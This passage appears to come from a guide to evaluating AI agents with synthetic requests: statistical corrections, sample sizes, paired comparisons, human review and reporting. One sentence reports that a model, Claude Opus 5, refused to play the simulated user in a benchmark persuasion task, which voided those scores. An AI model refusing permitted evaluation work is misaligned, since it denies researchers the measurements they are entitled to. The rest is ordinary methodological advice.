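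Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use data from earlier tasks instead. For each earlier task with both real and synthetic data, they subtract the synthetic result from the real one. They then shift and widen the new task's synthetic interval enough to allow for most of these gaps. In a survey experiment, GPT-3.5 played respondents who rated social and political groups from 0 to 100. Intervals calculated as if its answers were real contained the true average for 3% of 33 questions, while the corrected intervals contained it for 97%. However, the corrected intervals had a median width of 30 points, so they were not very informative.

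The correction worked better on Arena data, where a machine's votes replaced human ones. The uncorrected intervals contained the true win rate for only 19% of the 73 models, while the corrected ones contained it for all 73, with a median width of 6.7 points. But the prompts were real, so this result is little evidence that the correction works for synthetic requests.

The shop would need at least 19 earlier agents with both kinds of score for a 90% interval of this type, or 39 for a 95% one. The new agent must also be comparable to the earlier ones. For example, if it is the first to run on the same model as the generator, it may have an advantage that the past gaps don't include.

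*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), by Bashari, Lee and colleagues, describes a way to use synthetic data that allows some extra risk of error. To decide whether agent A beats agent B, an evaluator runs three tests: one on the real data at the usual 5% level, one on the real data at a looser level such as 7%, and one on the real and synthetic data together at 5%. A wins if it passes the first test or both of the others. The chance of wrongly declaring A better never exceeds the looser level, here 7%, even if the synthetic data is useless.

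This safety limits how much synthetic requests can help. In a standard one-sided test, A's lead on real requests must reach 1.64 standard errors at the 5% level and 1.48 at the 7% level. Even perfect synthetic requests therefore lower the lead A needs by only about 10%.

Bashari and colleagues also suggest first testing whether results on the synthetic and real data differ significantly, and discarding the synthetic data if they do. With 30 real messages, this test would detect only large differences. Looking at the synthetic data isn't a reliable check either. In their image experiment, generated pictures of Siberian huskies seemed good, but when a method was calibrated on generated pictures alone, its set of candidate answers included the right one only 60% of the time for that breed, against a target of 95%.

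### How many real requests a comparison needs

Suppose two agents have success rates near 70% and differ by 1.5 points. If the shop tests them on separate samples of n requests, the 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

This falls to 1.5 points when n is a little over 7,000. Even then, the shop would detect the difference only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it.

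Testing both agents on the same requests reduces the number of requests needed, because those that both agents get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. If q is the share of requests on which exactly one agent succeeds and d is the difference in success rates, the variance per request is q − d². For independent samples, it is 0.42.

| How the shop tests the agents | Requests for a margin of 1.5 points | Requests for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
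|---|---|---|
| Separate requests for each agent | 7,200 per agent | 14,700 per agent |
| Same requests, results differ on 20% | 3,400 | 7,000 |
| Same requests, results differ on 10% | 1,700 | 3,500 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever possible. In his example, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and he says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of half.

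A shop with few labels can also reduce the variance of an agent's score by running the agent several times on each labelled request, since one label can score any number of runs. If the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across requests, then by Miller's formula, four runs per request halve the variance compared with one run. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which requests the shop happened to collect.

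Related requests give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for questions sharing a passage. The same problem arises when a generator writes 500 messages by varying 30 real ones. The shop should treat all the variants of one message as a group, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can do.

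### Choosing what people check

People can check whether the synthetic requests and labels are valid, and whether the agents rank in the same order with real users as they do on synthetic requests. These checks need different samples.

To estimate the share of synthetic requests that are valid, reviewers should check a similar number of randomly chosen requests from every scenario. If they instead allocate 300 checks in proportion to each scenario's share of real requests, a scenario with a 5% share gets 15 checks. If 40% of that scenario's requests are valid, the margin of error would be 25 points, compared with 10 points for 100 checks. After checking similar numbers, reviewers can calculate the overall validity rate by weighting each scenario's rate by its share of real requests.

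Within each scenario, the sample should include easy requests, hard requests, and some that every agent fails. The evaluator should sort requests by difficulty using one set of runs and score the agents on another. Using the same runs for both probably inflated the calibration error in Seshadri and colleagues' trial.

A shop that only wants to choose between two agents can save reviewers' time by having them start with the requests on which the agents' results differ. If both agents leave the database in the same state and give the customer the same information, they get the same score whatever the right label is. To estimate an agent's absolute score, reviewers still need to label a random sample of the requests on which the results match.

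To test the ranking, both agents should be tried by people on the same tasks. Because people learn from a first attempt, it's better to give each task to two people and randomly assign one agent to each. If the agents were equally good, the human result would still match the synthetic order half the time by chance. The human result supports the ranking only if the confidence interval for the difference between the agents' scores with people lies entirely on the side of zero that the synthetic test predicted. An interval that includes zero leaves the question open. If there are many agents, most of the conversations should go to pairs with close scores near the top of the ranking.

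The shop should also test its analysis by comparing an agent with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from the same model. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between the samples, its margins of error are too narrow. The paper cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

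### What to report

Readers need to know the name and version of both the generator and the judge, along with the instructions and material each was given, so they can see whether a tested agent runs on a related model. For example, *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) names GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the models that built its test, describes what each did, and uses a judge that isn't among the tested models.

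The report should give validity for each scenario, along with how many requests people checked and how many they rejected. An overall figure can hide a scenario that failed completely. In *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests agents with several simulated users, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task. The agents scored zero there, and *MIMESIS* notes that these zeros don't measure their ability.

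The same goes for scores. In *MIMESIS*, with GPT-5.6 as the simulated user, an agent trained with a method called CSD averaged 32.4, and one trained with UserRL+ averaged 31.1. But the CSD agent did worse on three of the eight kinds of task, including the one based on τ-bench, where it scored 15.2 against 19.4. A shop whose work resembles that task might reasonably choose the UserRL+ agent. Evaluations should report the number of requests and a standard error for each score, and the paired difference and its margin of error for each comparison.

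Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with a second generator from another company, keeping the goals and labels the same so that only the wording of the requests changes. If the agents' ranking changes by more than chance would explain, the synthetic test can't show which agent is better. If the ranking stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on one generator's writing style, though both generators may still produce requests that are more polite than those of real customers.
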